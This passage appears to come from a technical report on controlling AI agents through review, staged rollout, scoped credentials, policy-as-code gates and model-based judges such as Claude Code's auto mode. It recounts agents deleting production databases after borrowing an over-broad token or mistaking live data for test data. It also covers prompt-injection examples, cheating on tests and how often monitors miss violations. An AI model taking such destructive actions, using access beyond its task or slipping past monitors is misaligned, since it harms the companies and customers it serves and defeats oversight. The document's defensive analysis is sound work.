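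They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The results don't show that human review was unnecessary, because automated reviewers took over much of the work and may have caught faults that people would otherwise have found. The results also come from a single company with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

A company can use fixed rules to save its reviewers' attention for the changes that need it. The online shop might require a person's approval for any edit to its payment code, login system or database structure, but let a change to its help pages merge after passing the tests. The rule should use the list of changed files, which the server can verify, rather than the agent's description of the change. Limiting how many pull requests each agent can have open would stop the queue from growing faster than people can clear it.

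The engineers at Bashi AI found reviews most useful when the reviewer checked the change against something outside the code, such as real data. In one case, a test had passed in CI but failed three of the five times an engineer ran it.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

Some faults will get past both the tests and the reviewers. A staged release limits how many customers they affect by sending only a small share of requests to the new version at first. If the new version does well, the deployment software gradually increases its share. If failures exceed a set level, the software performs an automatic rollback, sending all requests to the old version again.

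Suppose the shop's new payment code has a fault that affects 1 request in 1,000, at random. The chance that it occurs at least once in n requests is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If the first stage serves 1,000 requests, the chance is about 63%:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So more than a third of the time, the stage would end without the fault occurring once. At 5,000 requests, the chance rises to 99.3%:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

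A rollout stage that lasts a fixed time may be far too short for a small shop. If only ten purchases go through the new code in the first hour, a fault that affects one purchase in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of showing up. The rule should therefore set a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time.

The fault also has to stand out from ordinary failures. Suppose 2 payments in 1,000 fail anyway because of expired cards and lost connections. In 5,000 requests, a good version would produce about 10 failures and the faulty one about 15, but both numbers vary by chance. A rule that rolls back at 16 failures would wrongly reject about 5% of good releases and catch the faulty one only 43% of the time. With 50,000 requests, the expected numbers are 100 and 150. Rolling back at 117 failures would catch the fault more than 99% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms. However,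 about 50 customers would experience the fault instead of 5.

A silent fault can pass however long the stage lasts. If the new code charges a customer twice and reports success both times, the monitoring software counts two successful payments. The fault will almost certainly occur among 5,000 requests, but it won't trigger a rollback. To catch it, the shop has to measure the result it cares about, for example by comparing the number of charges with the number of orders. Other faults, such as one that affects only the monthly invoices, don't occur during the first stage.

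A rollback restores the old code but not the old data. If the new version charged customers twice, they still need refunds. If it changed the database's structure, the old version may not be able to read the database. It is safer to add new fields in one release and remove the old ones in a later release, once a rollback is no longer likely.

### Separate environments and credentials

An agent that has the password to a live database can change the data without a pull request or a staged release. To prevent this, companies separate the production environment, which serves customers, from a staging environment, where they try out changes. Each needs its own database and credentials, so that a staging program with the wrong address can't access customers' data. The deployment system can hold the production credentials and use them only for approved code.

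Changes to servers and databases can go through a gate as well. Many companies describe these systems in files. Before changing anything, a tool compares the files with what is running and lists everything it would create, alter or delete. A policy engine can check this plan with a rule such as:

deny(plan) ⇔ (the plan deletes a production database) and (no authorized person has approved the deletion)

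This rule checks the planned effect, so the wording of the agent's request doesn't matter. But it can't stop a deletion that never appears in a plan.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

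The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes, including the production one. The deletion required a single request and took nine seconds.

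The agent's instructions banned destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken its rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but the instructions didn't prevent the deletion, and nothing else blocked it.

The first missing protection was a limit on the credential's scope. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, that the token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, and a staging token should have kept the agent away from the production volume. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane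 also complained that a token couldn't be limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the separation didn't protect production because the token worked in both.

Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, so that customers could change their minds, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a database through the same API on 13 April. A Railway employee replied in the help forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

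Railway also kept a volume's backups with the volume, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume deleted them. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway could restore the data because it also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane that Sunday. PocketOS had not known it could rely on those backups. A company should keep its own backup with a different provider and practise restoring it.

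### Live databases mistaken for test ones

In July 2026, an agent emptied a live database because it treated the database as disposable. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* is based on a developer's report about a personal website. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the production database and let it repair the structure without supervision.

The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma uses a "shadow" database for this, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. Antipov reports that the site lost its user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were still missing after the rebuild because the project's outdated files didn't describe them. The developer later recovered or recreated most of the content.

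A command rule that matched words like "delete" would have missed this command because it was called "diff", which normally means a harmless comparison. The missing protections were a separate test database and a restricted account. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete tables, the live database would have rejected Prisma's request.

Two weeks earlier, another developer had lost live data. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the engineer Bruno Lemos reports asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to create sample data for local tests. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that emptied the users table. The wrong address came from the project's settings, which listed the live database as the test database, so a person who ran the same clean-up would have lost the same data.

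A simple gate could have caught the mistake. The company can put a marker in every disposable database and have the clean-up program stop if it doesn't find one. The production database can also refuse connections from developers' computers, which protects it from programs that don't check for the marker.

A hosting platform can separate development and production databases automatically, so that customers don't have to set this up. Replit, which offers an online coding agent, introduced this separation and improved its rollback systems after its agent deleted a customer's production data in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

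Railway's 48-hour delay wouldn't have helped in either of the July 2026 cases, because it applies to deleting a whole volume, and these commands deleted data inside a database that stayed in place. Recovering the data requires a backup taken just before the command ran and stored under an account that the agent's credentials can't access.

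## Who writes the rules and who may change them

An agent that can edit its own rules can make the gate return any verdict, so the rules need at least as much protection as the backups. They must also be correct, and many of them start as sentences written for human staff.

### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose an airline has the policy "refund only unused tickets within 24 hours". An employee can ask a supervisor about an odd case, but a gate needs its answer in advance. The sentence leaves several decisions open:

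| Words | Open question | Choice in this example |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" | Does a voucher count as a refund? | Yes, so the rule covers the voucher tool too |
| "unused" | Is a return ticket unused after the outward flight? What if the customer missed the flight? | No flight on the ticket may have departed |
| "within 24 hours" | After purchase or before departure? | After purchase |
| "within 24 hours" | Does the clock stop when the customer asks or when the agent calls the tool? | When the customer asks |
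| "only" | What if the airline cancels the flight? | The customer can get a refund at any time |

These choices affect how much money the airline pays out and to whom, so the manager responsible for refunds should make them. If nobody does, the programmer or model that writes the rule will make them by default. The rule then becomes:

allow(refund) ⇔ (the airline cancelled the flight) or (no flight on the ticket has departed and t_request − t_purchase ≤ 24 hours)

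The author next needs a trustworthy source for each fact. The booking record holds the purchase time, the server timestamps the customer's message, and the airline's operations system tracks departures and cancellations. The agent supplies only the booking number. If a fact is missing, the gate can pass the request to a person.

Code should do the arithmetic, rather than a language model. When *NOMOS* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge airline actions, the model four times classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour window.

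The tests should include cases just inside and outside each limit:

- A customer asks 23 hours and 59 minutes after purchase, before any departure. The gate allows the refund.
- A customer asks after 24 hours and one minute. The gate denies it.
- A customer asks two hours after purchase but has flown the outward leg. The gate denies it.
- The airline cancels a flight that the customer booked three months ago. The gate allows it.
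- The booking has no purchase time. The gate asks a person.

After these tests, the airline can run the rule in log-only mode and then enforce it. Real requests will probably raise questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether changing a ticket restarts the 24 hours. The manager answers each question, and the author revises the rule and adds a test.

An exception may also be in a different part of the policy from the rule it qualifies. In *NOMOS*, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocked every call to the flight-update tool for such tickets. Another clause lets customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, so the gate wrongly refused those upgrades. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

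### Rules that a model drafts

A language model can draft rules much faster than a person. Zheng and colleagues had one translate all 607 enforceable instructions in their collection into ActPlane rules, which took 34 minutes. Every rule compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. A rule that compiles can still block the wrong thing, so two models cross-checked all the translations and people reviewed 100 of them.

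Some rules drafted by models can't work at all. In *NOMOS*, a small open model produced 79 candidate rules for an airline and 53 for a shop. Simple checks against the list of tools found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. In a separate drafting run without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not have worked. A stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

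The compiler can also leave out parts of the policy. It drafted rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop policy's twelve. A reviewer who reads only the finished rules won't notice a missing one, so someone should go through the policy and mark which rule, if any, enforces each sentence.

### Progent: a new policy for each task

A fixed set of rules has to cover every task an agent might receive. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a narrower policy for each task. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use, and ordinary software blocks any other call.

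In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy changes as the agent learns more:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting posts to that name.
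4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside text. After each tool call, it decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need an update. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that an update might be needed.

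A solver, a program that settles logical formulas, then compares the new policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ is a narrowing when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

To test this, the solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

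Suppose the current policy allows payments of up to $100 to Bob. Reducing the limit to $50 narrows the policy, but also adding Carol makes the change an expansion, because the current policy doesn't allow even a $20 payment to her. A model therefore can't add a new permission unnoticed by combining it with several restrictions.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval.

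With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent had little effect on ordinary work. *NOMOS* quotes Progent's figures for AgentDojo, where the agent completed 79.4% of tasks without Progent and 76.3% with it, and Shi and colleagues report that task success on ASB stayed comparable. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval.

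### What Progent's guarantee covers

The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the approval step did not produce these results. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which reduced the attack success rate to 2.5% even with updates switched off. Denying every expansion brought the rate slightly below 1.0%, and manual review brought it to zero. For the manual review, the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients, so zero is a best case.

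The solver can't distinguish a good expansion from a bad one. In the example, the updates that add Slack and outgoing email both add tools after the agent has read an email, so only the approver can judge whether each is good. A person who sees few requests may read each one more carefully, but one mistaken approval widens the limit for the rest of the task.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the first policy is right. If that policy allows payments to anyone, every later policy can too. *NOMOS* reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model and found that successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 remaining attacks came from two requests to pay a bill, one of which was "pay the bill, like last month". That request doesn't give the recipient's account number, so a policy written from it couldn't limit the payment to that account, and the attacker's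 account number was allowed.

A first policy that is too narrow causes false blocks. In the same rerun, success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%, although there were only 16 tasks. The loss can be much larger when the agent has to find out what to do as it works. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with many such tasks, found that GPT-4o agents completed far fewer of them with any of the tested defences than with none. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran Progent on this benchmark with four models. The agents completed 47% to 77% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 3% to 22% with Progent. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competing system, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

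### Three other ways to check drafted rules

Progent checks changes to a policy. Three other systems check the drafted rules themselves, each in a different way.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a model to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. Fixed software checks the syntax, confirms that the rules fit the tools, and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model judges whether the rules match the original text. The first model then revises its draft in response to both.

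Mondl and colleagues tested the system on a medical-records benchmark with a policy of 88 rules. It covered more of the policy than an earlier team, which had coded 23 of the rules by hand. They then replayed recorded runs to count how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. The rules would have blocked every run that tried to change a record in the hostile tests, and 94% to 100% of such runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's tools.

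A gate that refused every change would have scored about the same. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. A live agent might have met both requirements after a refusal. The experiment measured how much of the policy the rules covered, so it can't show whether a hospital could work with them.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go further and prove that a piece of policy code meets a formal statement. A model writes the code and also writes constraints for it. A precondition describes what must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition describes what must be true afterwards. In the usual notation:

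{precondition} code {postcondition}

The system first asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the code, and a program verifier tries to prove that the code meets its constraints for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

VeriGuard cut the attack success rate on ASB from 50–64% to zero with all four models tested. A simpler defence that asked a model to judge each action also reached zero, but it interfered more with the agent's work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence. VeriGuard also made every access decision correctly on a hospital database benchmark. On a web-browsing benchmark, it caught at least 99% of violations, but up to one in eleven of its blocks was wrong.

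The proof covers only part of the path from an action to a verdict. While the agent works, another model reads the agent's data and fills in the inputs to the policy code, so a wrong input can still produce a wrong verdict.

ActGov's solver checks a whole set of rules against safety requirements that its developers wrote in advance. One requirement might be that the agent never sends data to an address it found in untrusted text. The rules use a limited set of facts and values, so the solver can search every combination for one that the rules allow and a requirement forbids. If it finds one, a model revises the rules. An administrator reviews the final set before anyone uses it.

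With ActGov, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, although only 4% to 11% succeeded on AgentDyn without a defense. The effect on ordinary work varied by model. On AgentDyn, an agent built on Qwen3.6-flash still completed 66.7% of its tasks, while one built on DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 76.7% to 60.0%.

The rules worked badly on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, the DeepSeek agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, although no attack succeeded. A company that adds tools or takes on new kinds of work should expect to revise its rules.

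| System | What fixed software checks | What a model does beforehand | What a model does while the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Whether an update permits any new call | Writes the first policy for the task | Proposes updates |
| Mondl and colleagues' system | Syntax, fit with the tools, contradictions and rules with no effect | Writes the rules and judges their meaning | Nothing |
| VeriGuard | Whether the code meets its constraints | Writes the code, constraints and tests | Fills in the code's inputs |
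| ActGov | Whether the rules can break a preset requirement | Drafts and revises the rules | Extracts some facts, such as where an address came from |

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

A proof shows only that the code satisfies the formal constraints. If a model misreads the airline's policy and allows refunds during the 24 hours before departure in both the code and the constraints, the code will pass verification and the airline will refund the wrong customers. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to check the constraints themselves.

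*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that should sort a list. The formal statement requires the output to be in increasing order, but whoever wrote it forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list therefore meets the requirement. The researchers also collected 182 faulty pairs of requirements and formal statements from textbook programs, and the code passed formal verification in every case.

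*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives two conditions for a correct translation. A formal statement is sound if everything it allows is intended, and complete if it allows everything intended. In a gate, an unsound rule lets violations through, and an incomplete rule blocks actions it should allow. No program can fully check either condition, because only the person who made the request knows what they intended.

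Software can still help that person find mistakes. In Amster and colleagues' method, one model describes the formal statement in plain English without seeing the original requirement, so it can't just repeat it. A second model compares the two English texts. On the textbook programs, the method caught 94.5% of the faulty pairs and wrongly flagged about 8% of the good ones. Company policies may be harder to check, since they have more exceptions and vaguer wording.

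*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check for access rules, and a person reviews the flagged rules before the system enforces any of them. The refund manager may not be able to read Cedar, but would probably notice the mistake in "customers can get a refund during the 24 hours before departure".

Translating a rule back into English can't settle an ambiguity in the original policy, because both readings of "within 24 hours" match the policy's words. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes translating a complete text from working out what an incomplete request means. Most company policies need some of both. A short list of example cases with the right verdicts, like the airline's tests, gives the manager something definite to approve.

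### An owner other than the agent

Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor was that it must resist tampering. A coding agent should therefore be unable to change any of the following without approval:

- permission rules, hooks and sandbox settings
- the secret scanner's list of exceptions
- protected tests, and the settings that choose which tests run
- workflow files, which may also hold the release steps
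- the failure level that triggers a rollback
- the file that names the owners of all these things

The agent can still propose a change to any of them, and it may be the first to notice that a rule is broken. But a named person must approve the change, and the gate should keep using the last approved version until then.

The data a rule checks needs protection too. If the airline's agent can reissue a ticket, and reissuing it resets the purchase time, the agent can make an old ticket eligible for a refund without changing the rule. Storing the original purchase time in a field the agent can't change prevents this.

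Rules on a developer's computer are hard to protect because the developer usually controls the settings. Claude Code administrators can deploy managed settings, which users and projects can't override except for a few security-sensitive ones. According to Anthropic, an administrator can make managed settings the only source of permission rules and disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

Where Claude Code combines rules from several sources, a denial at any level overrides permission at every other level. A project can therefore add restrictions to the company's rules but can't remove any. Projects can also supply allow rules, which would be risky in code downloaded from a stranger, so Claude Code ignores them until the developer agrees to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny rules immediately. Progent likewise accepts restrictions automatically and requires approval for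 new permissions.

Add-ons called mods can approve tool calls, including calls that a deny rule refuses, unless the computer has managed settings or a company login, which prevent such overrides by default. The same deny rule may therefore give weaker protection to a developer who works outside the company's setup.

Progent also lets a company, a developer and a user each add fixed rules, but it combines them differently, by applying the highest-ranking rule that explicitly allows or forbids a call. This means a user can't override a company's prohibition, but it also means a task's own policy can't tighten a broad company permission. Companies that use this scheme should therefore keep their top-level permissions narrow.

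At Bashi AI, the account that ran many agent sessions could also turn off branch protection on main, including the rule that someone else must approve a merge. Only an account that agents don't use should be able to change such settings, and any change should alert someone else.

### Reviewing a change to the rules

A rule change should have its own pull request, because a reviewer may miss one line added to a permissions file in an 800-line change. A merge rule can require the rule owner's approval whenever a protected file changes.

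A small edit to a rule can change many decisions, so reading the new rule isn't enough. The company can run the old and new versions on the same recorded actions and list every action whose verdict differs. Suppose the airline wants to extend its refund window from 24 to 48 hours. If last month's records contain 2,000 requests and 60 of them change from deny to allow, the manager can read those 60 and add up the cost.

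A replay can miss a rule that is wrong only some of the time. *NOMOS* flags a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. The faulty rule on cabin upgrades was below that threshold, so the replay did not flag it. A person should also read a sample of refusals, especially from rules that block often.

Where a solver can compare the two versions of the rules, it can detect new permissions that don't appear in the records. The company could then require a higher level of approval for changes that expand permissions. Changes that narrow them still need tests, because a rule requiring customer identification before every tool call would also narrow permissions, and it would stop all the work.

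An auditor who replays a disputed decision needs the rules as they stood at the time, so the company should keep every old version and log which version produced each verdict. *NOMOS* keeps the policy sentence with each rule, which also helps the company find the rules it must revise when that sentence changes.

During an emergency, the rule owner may need to block all refunds within minutes. Lifting the block counts as an expansion, but returning to the last approved version shouldn't need a full review. If it did, people might hesitate to impose the block.

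### Pressure to loosen

False blocks draw more complaints than missed violations, which creates steady pressure to weaken a gate. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to disable protections altogether.

Sometimes the complaint is justified, as with the baggage gate, which had 5% precision and needed repair or removal. In other cases, a looser rule saves work but allows some actions that the stricter rule would have blocked. The first version of the banking policy in *NOMOS* required the customer to confirm each change separately. This blocked legitimate work because AgentDojo's customers give only one instruction and can't answer questions. The researchers replaced the rule with a check that the customer had asked for the change. The new check counted a payment as requested if it went to anyone the customer had paid before.

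The new version blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacks, the hidden instruction led the agent to make an unwanted payment to someone the customer had paid before, and the gate allowed it. The original rule would have held those payments until the customer confirmed them.

Before loosening a rule, its owner should check what the false blocks have in common. If most involve customers whose flights moved by several hours, the airline can add an exception for those customers and keep the 24-hour limit for everyone else. A temporary exception should have an end date that the gate enforces, because nobody is likely to complain that a rule is still too loose.

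## What fixed rules cannot decide, and what model-based judges add

Even a correct and well-protected rule can't enforce every policy a company might want. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. The result also covers gates that refuse a call and let the agent continue, because Schneider found that this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

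### What a monitor can enforce

If the online shop's policy is "never pay an unapproved supplier", an agent breaks it at a particular payment, and nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. The monitor can stop that payment. If the policy is "every complaint is eventually answered", there is never a moment at which the monitor should step in. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still answer at the next step, and stopping the agent would only make an answer less likely.

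The payment policy is a safety property, which means that any violation shows after a finite number of steps. If σ is a run that breaks the policy and σᵢ is its first i steps, then:

for some i, every possible continuation of σᵢ also breaks the policy

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch an agent and stop it can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce all of them. "Answer every complaint within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the violation is certain once 24 hours pass without an answer, but the monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

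Rules against leaking information are even harder to enforce. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, but a monitor has access only to the run that happened. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file". FORGE's rules on tainted data are an example.

Later researchers studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, and proved that these can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. For the shop, such a monitor could move a complaint to a staff member's queue after 20 hours. That makes an answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

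### Four limits of a fixed rule

Even when a policy is a safety property, a fixed rule sometimes can't enforce it because the recorded state lacks a necessary fact. For example, a customer reports that a parcel never arrived, but the courier's record shows a delivery because a neighbour took it in. The gate can check only the record, so the shop has to collect better evidence, such as a signature, or let a person decide.

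Other rules need judgement. A shop might offer a voucher for "serious inconvenience", which would cover a wedding dress that arrives a day late but probably not a pair of socks. If the shop relied on a fixed list of products and delays, it would get many cases wrong.

Steps that the rules permit individually can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a coat costs the shop $60 and sells for $80. The rules let an agent give a 20% discount, which reduces the price to $64, and also accept a $10 voucher, which reduces it to $54. The shop then loses $6 on the sale. A minimum final price would prevent this, but someone has to think of the combination first.

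Finally, the action may bypass the gate. A company might check every outgoing email for customer data but not the notes on calendar invitations, which can reach the same outsiders. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one.

A model-based judge could help with the vouchers and might detect that the coat is selling at a loss. But it can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, or block an action that isn't sent to it for review.

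### The argument for deterministic boundaries

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no amount of training can replace a fixed gate. Their argument has five steps:

1. A language model receives its instructions and any documents it retrieves as a single stream of text. The labels that mark some of it as instructions are also text, so an outsider can imitate them.
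2. If a system decides what counts as an instruction from the text alone, an outsider can write something that passes as one. Training can make this harder but can't rule it out.
3. This is most dangerous for an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. An attacker then needs only to find wording that works.
4. A checker outside the model doesn't have this weakness. The agent chooses from a fixed set of action types, and ordinary code allows or denies each proposal based on its details and context, such as the user's identity.
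5. If the checker is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, since an action takes effect only if the checker allows it. It is useful in practice because it narrows what a company has to verify to the checker, the facts it uses and any ways to bypass it. The claim about training is less useful for a decision, because it establishes that a learned filter can fail but not how often. A company might accept a small failure rate for vouchers but not for bank transfers.

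The guarantee covers authorization but not whether the outcome is good. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones. Similarly, a gate that allows any refund below $500 will allow a $450 refund to a customer who never paid for anything.

They also answer several objections. One is that better training will solve the problem. They reply that training affects what a model tries to do, whereas permission depends on facts about the company and the user. Another objection is that a fixed set of actions is too restrictive, to which they reply that a company can add any action it needs.

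They largely concede that good gates are hard to design. No program can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe, so their checker enforces only the policies that people write. They propose that a gate should wrongly block less than 5% of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10%, but these are targets, not results. FORGE's provenance policy would have missed the second target, because it stopped about a quarter of the ordinary tasks that agents otherwise completed.

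### Matching the enforcement to the policy

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) classifies policies by how precise they are and how firmly a mechanism can enforce them. A list of forbidden words is precise, so code can enforce it. "Prevent hateful speech" is vague and needs a trained model. A policy against flattering users has no fixed test, so the best available control is model-based and uncertain.

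Enforcing a precise rule with a vague mechanism is a mistake. Baracaldo calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement when developers rely on a prompt to make a model follow a rule that code could have enforced, and blames this practice for an agent's deletion of a production database. The classification comes from a survey of existing systems, so it doesn't measure how much each choice matters. But it fits the drug-safety experiment, in which a monitor stopped the unapproved queries that instructions alone had failed to stop.

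Many policies have both a vague and a precise part. In "give a voucher of up to $20 for serious inconvenience", a judge can decide whether the inconvenience is serious while code enforces the $20 limit. The code also limits the damage if someone manipulates the judge into a bad decision. If the code also limits the shop to 50 vouchers a day, a judge that approves every request can cost the shop at most $1,000 a day.

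### What a judge adds and what it costs

A judge can consider what people mean and apply a general instruction to a case that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the judge blocked Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after Claude couldn't upload it to an internal drive. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A fixed rule could have stopped either action only if the rule's author had anticipated it. In Ghosh's study of cheating on tests, the judge caught about twice as many cheats as the fixed rules did.

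A model-based judge makes mistakes, and it may not make the same ones each time. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's judge, given the same 24 forbidden actions three times, approved 13, then 10, then 16. An auditor who replays a disputed decision may therefore get a different verdict.

Any text a model-based judge receives can also sway its verdict, including text from a hostile web page or the agent's own explanation of why an action is safe.

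### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a judge in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the judge checks. Tools that can't change anything run without a check, as do actions covered by a user's narrow allow rules. File edits inside the project also skip the judge, because an engineer can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the judge. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands run unchecked.

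The judge works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first flagged.

| | False blocks in 10,000 real tool calls | Misses in 52 real cases of overreach | Misses in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

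The second stage removes most false blocks, but it also releases some actions that the first stage rightly flagged. The 17% miss rate amounts to about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might interpret "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

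To make the judge harder to persuade, the harness gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's explanations and the tools' results. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the judge directly, although the agent could still copy some of it into a tool call. But the judge also loses some useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the judge can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

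After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If the program is running without an interface, nobody can answer, so it ends.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It supported the decision with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the judge blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

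The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose work was at risk. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading frequent prompts, but it doesn't show that the judge is better than a careful reviewer.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work, so auto mode's judge may not account for the whole difference.

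Apollo Research, an outside safety company, tested the judge by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without the judge, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

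### Judges that don't know the rule

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on tasks with unclear limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 such tasks, including clearing out old files and restarting services. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, partly because project file edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something, never reached the judge. Among the actions that did reach it, the judge missed 70.3% of violations and wrongly blocked 31.9% of permitted actions.

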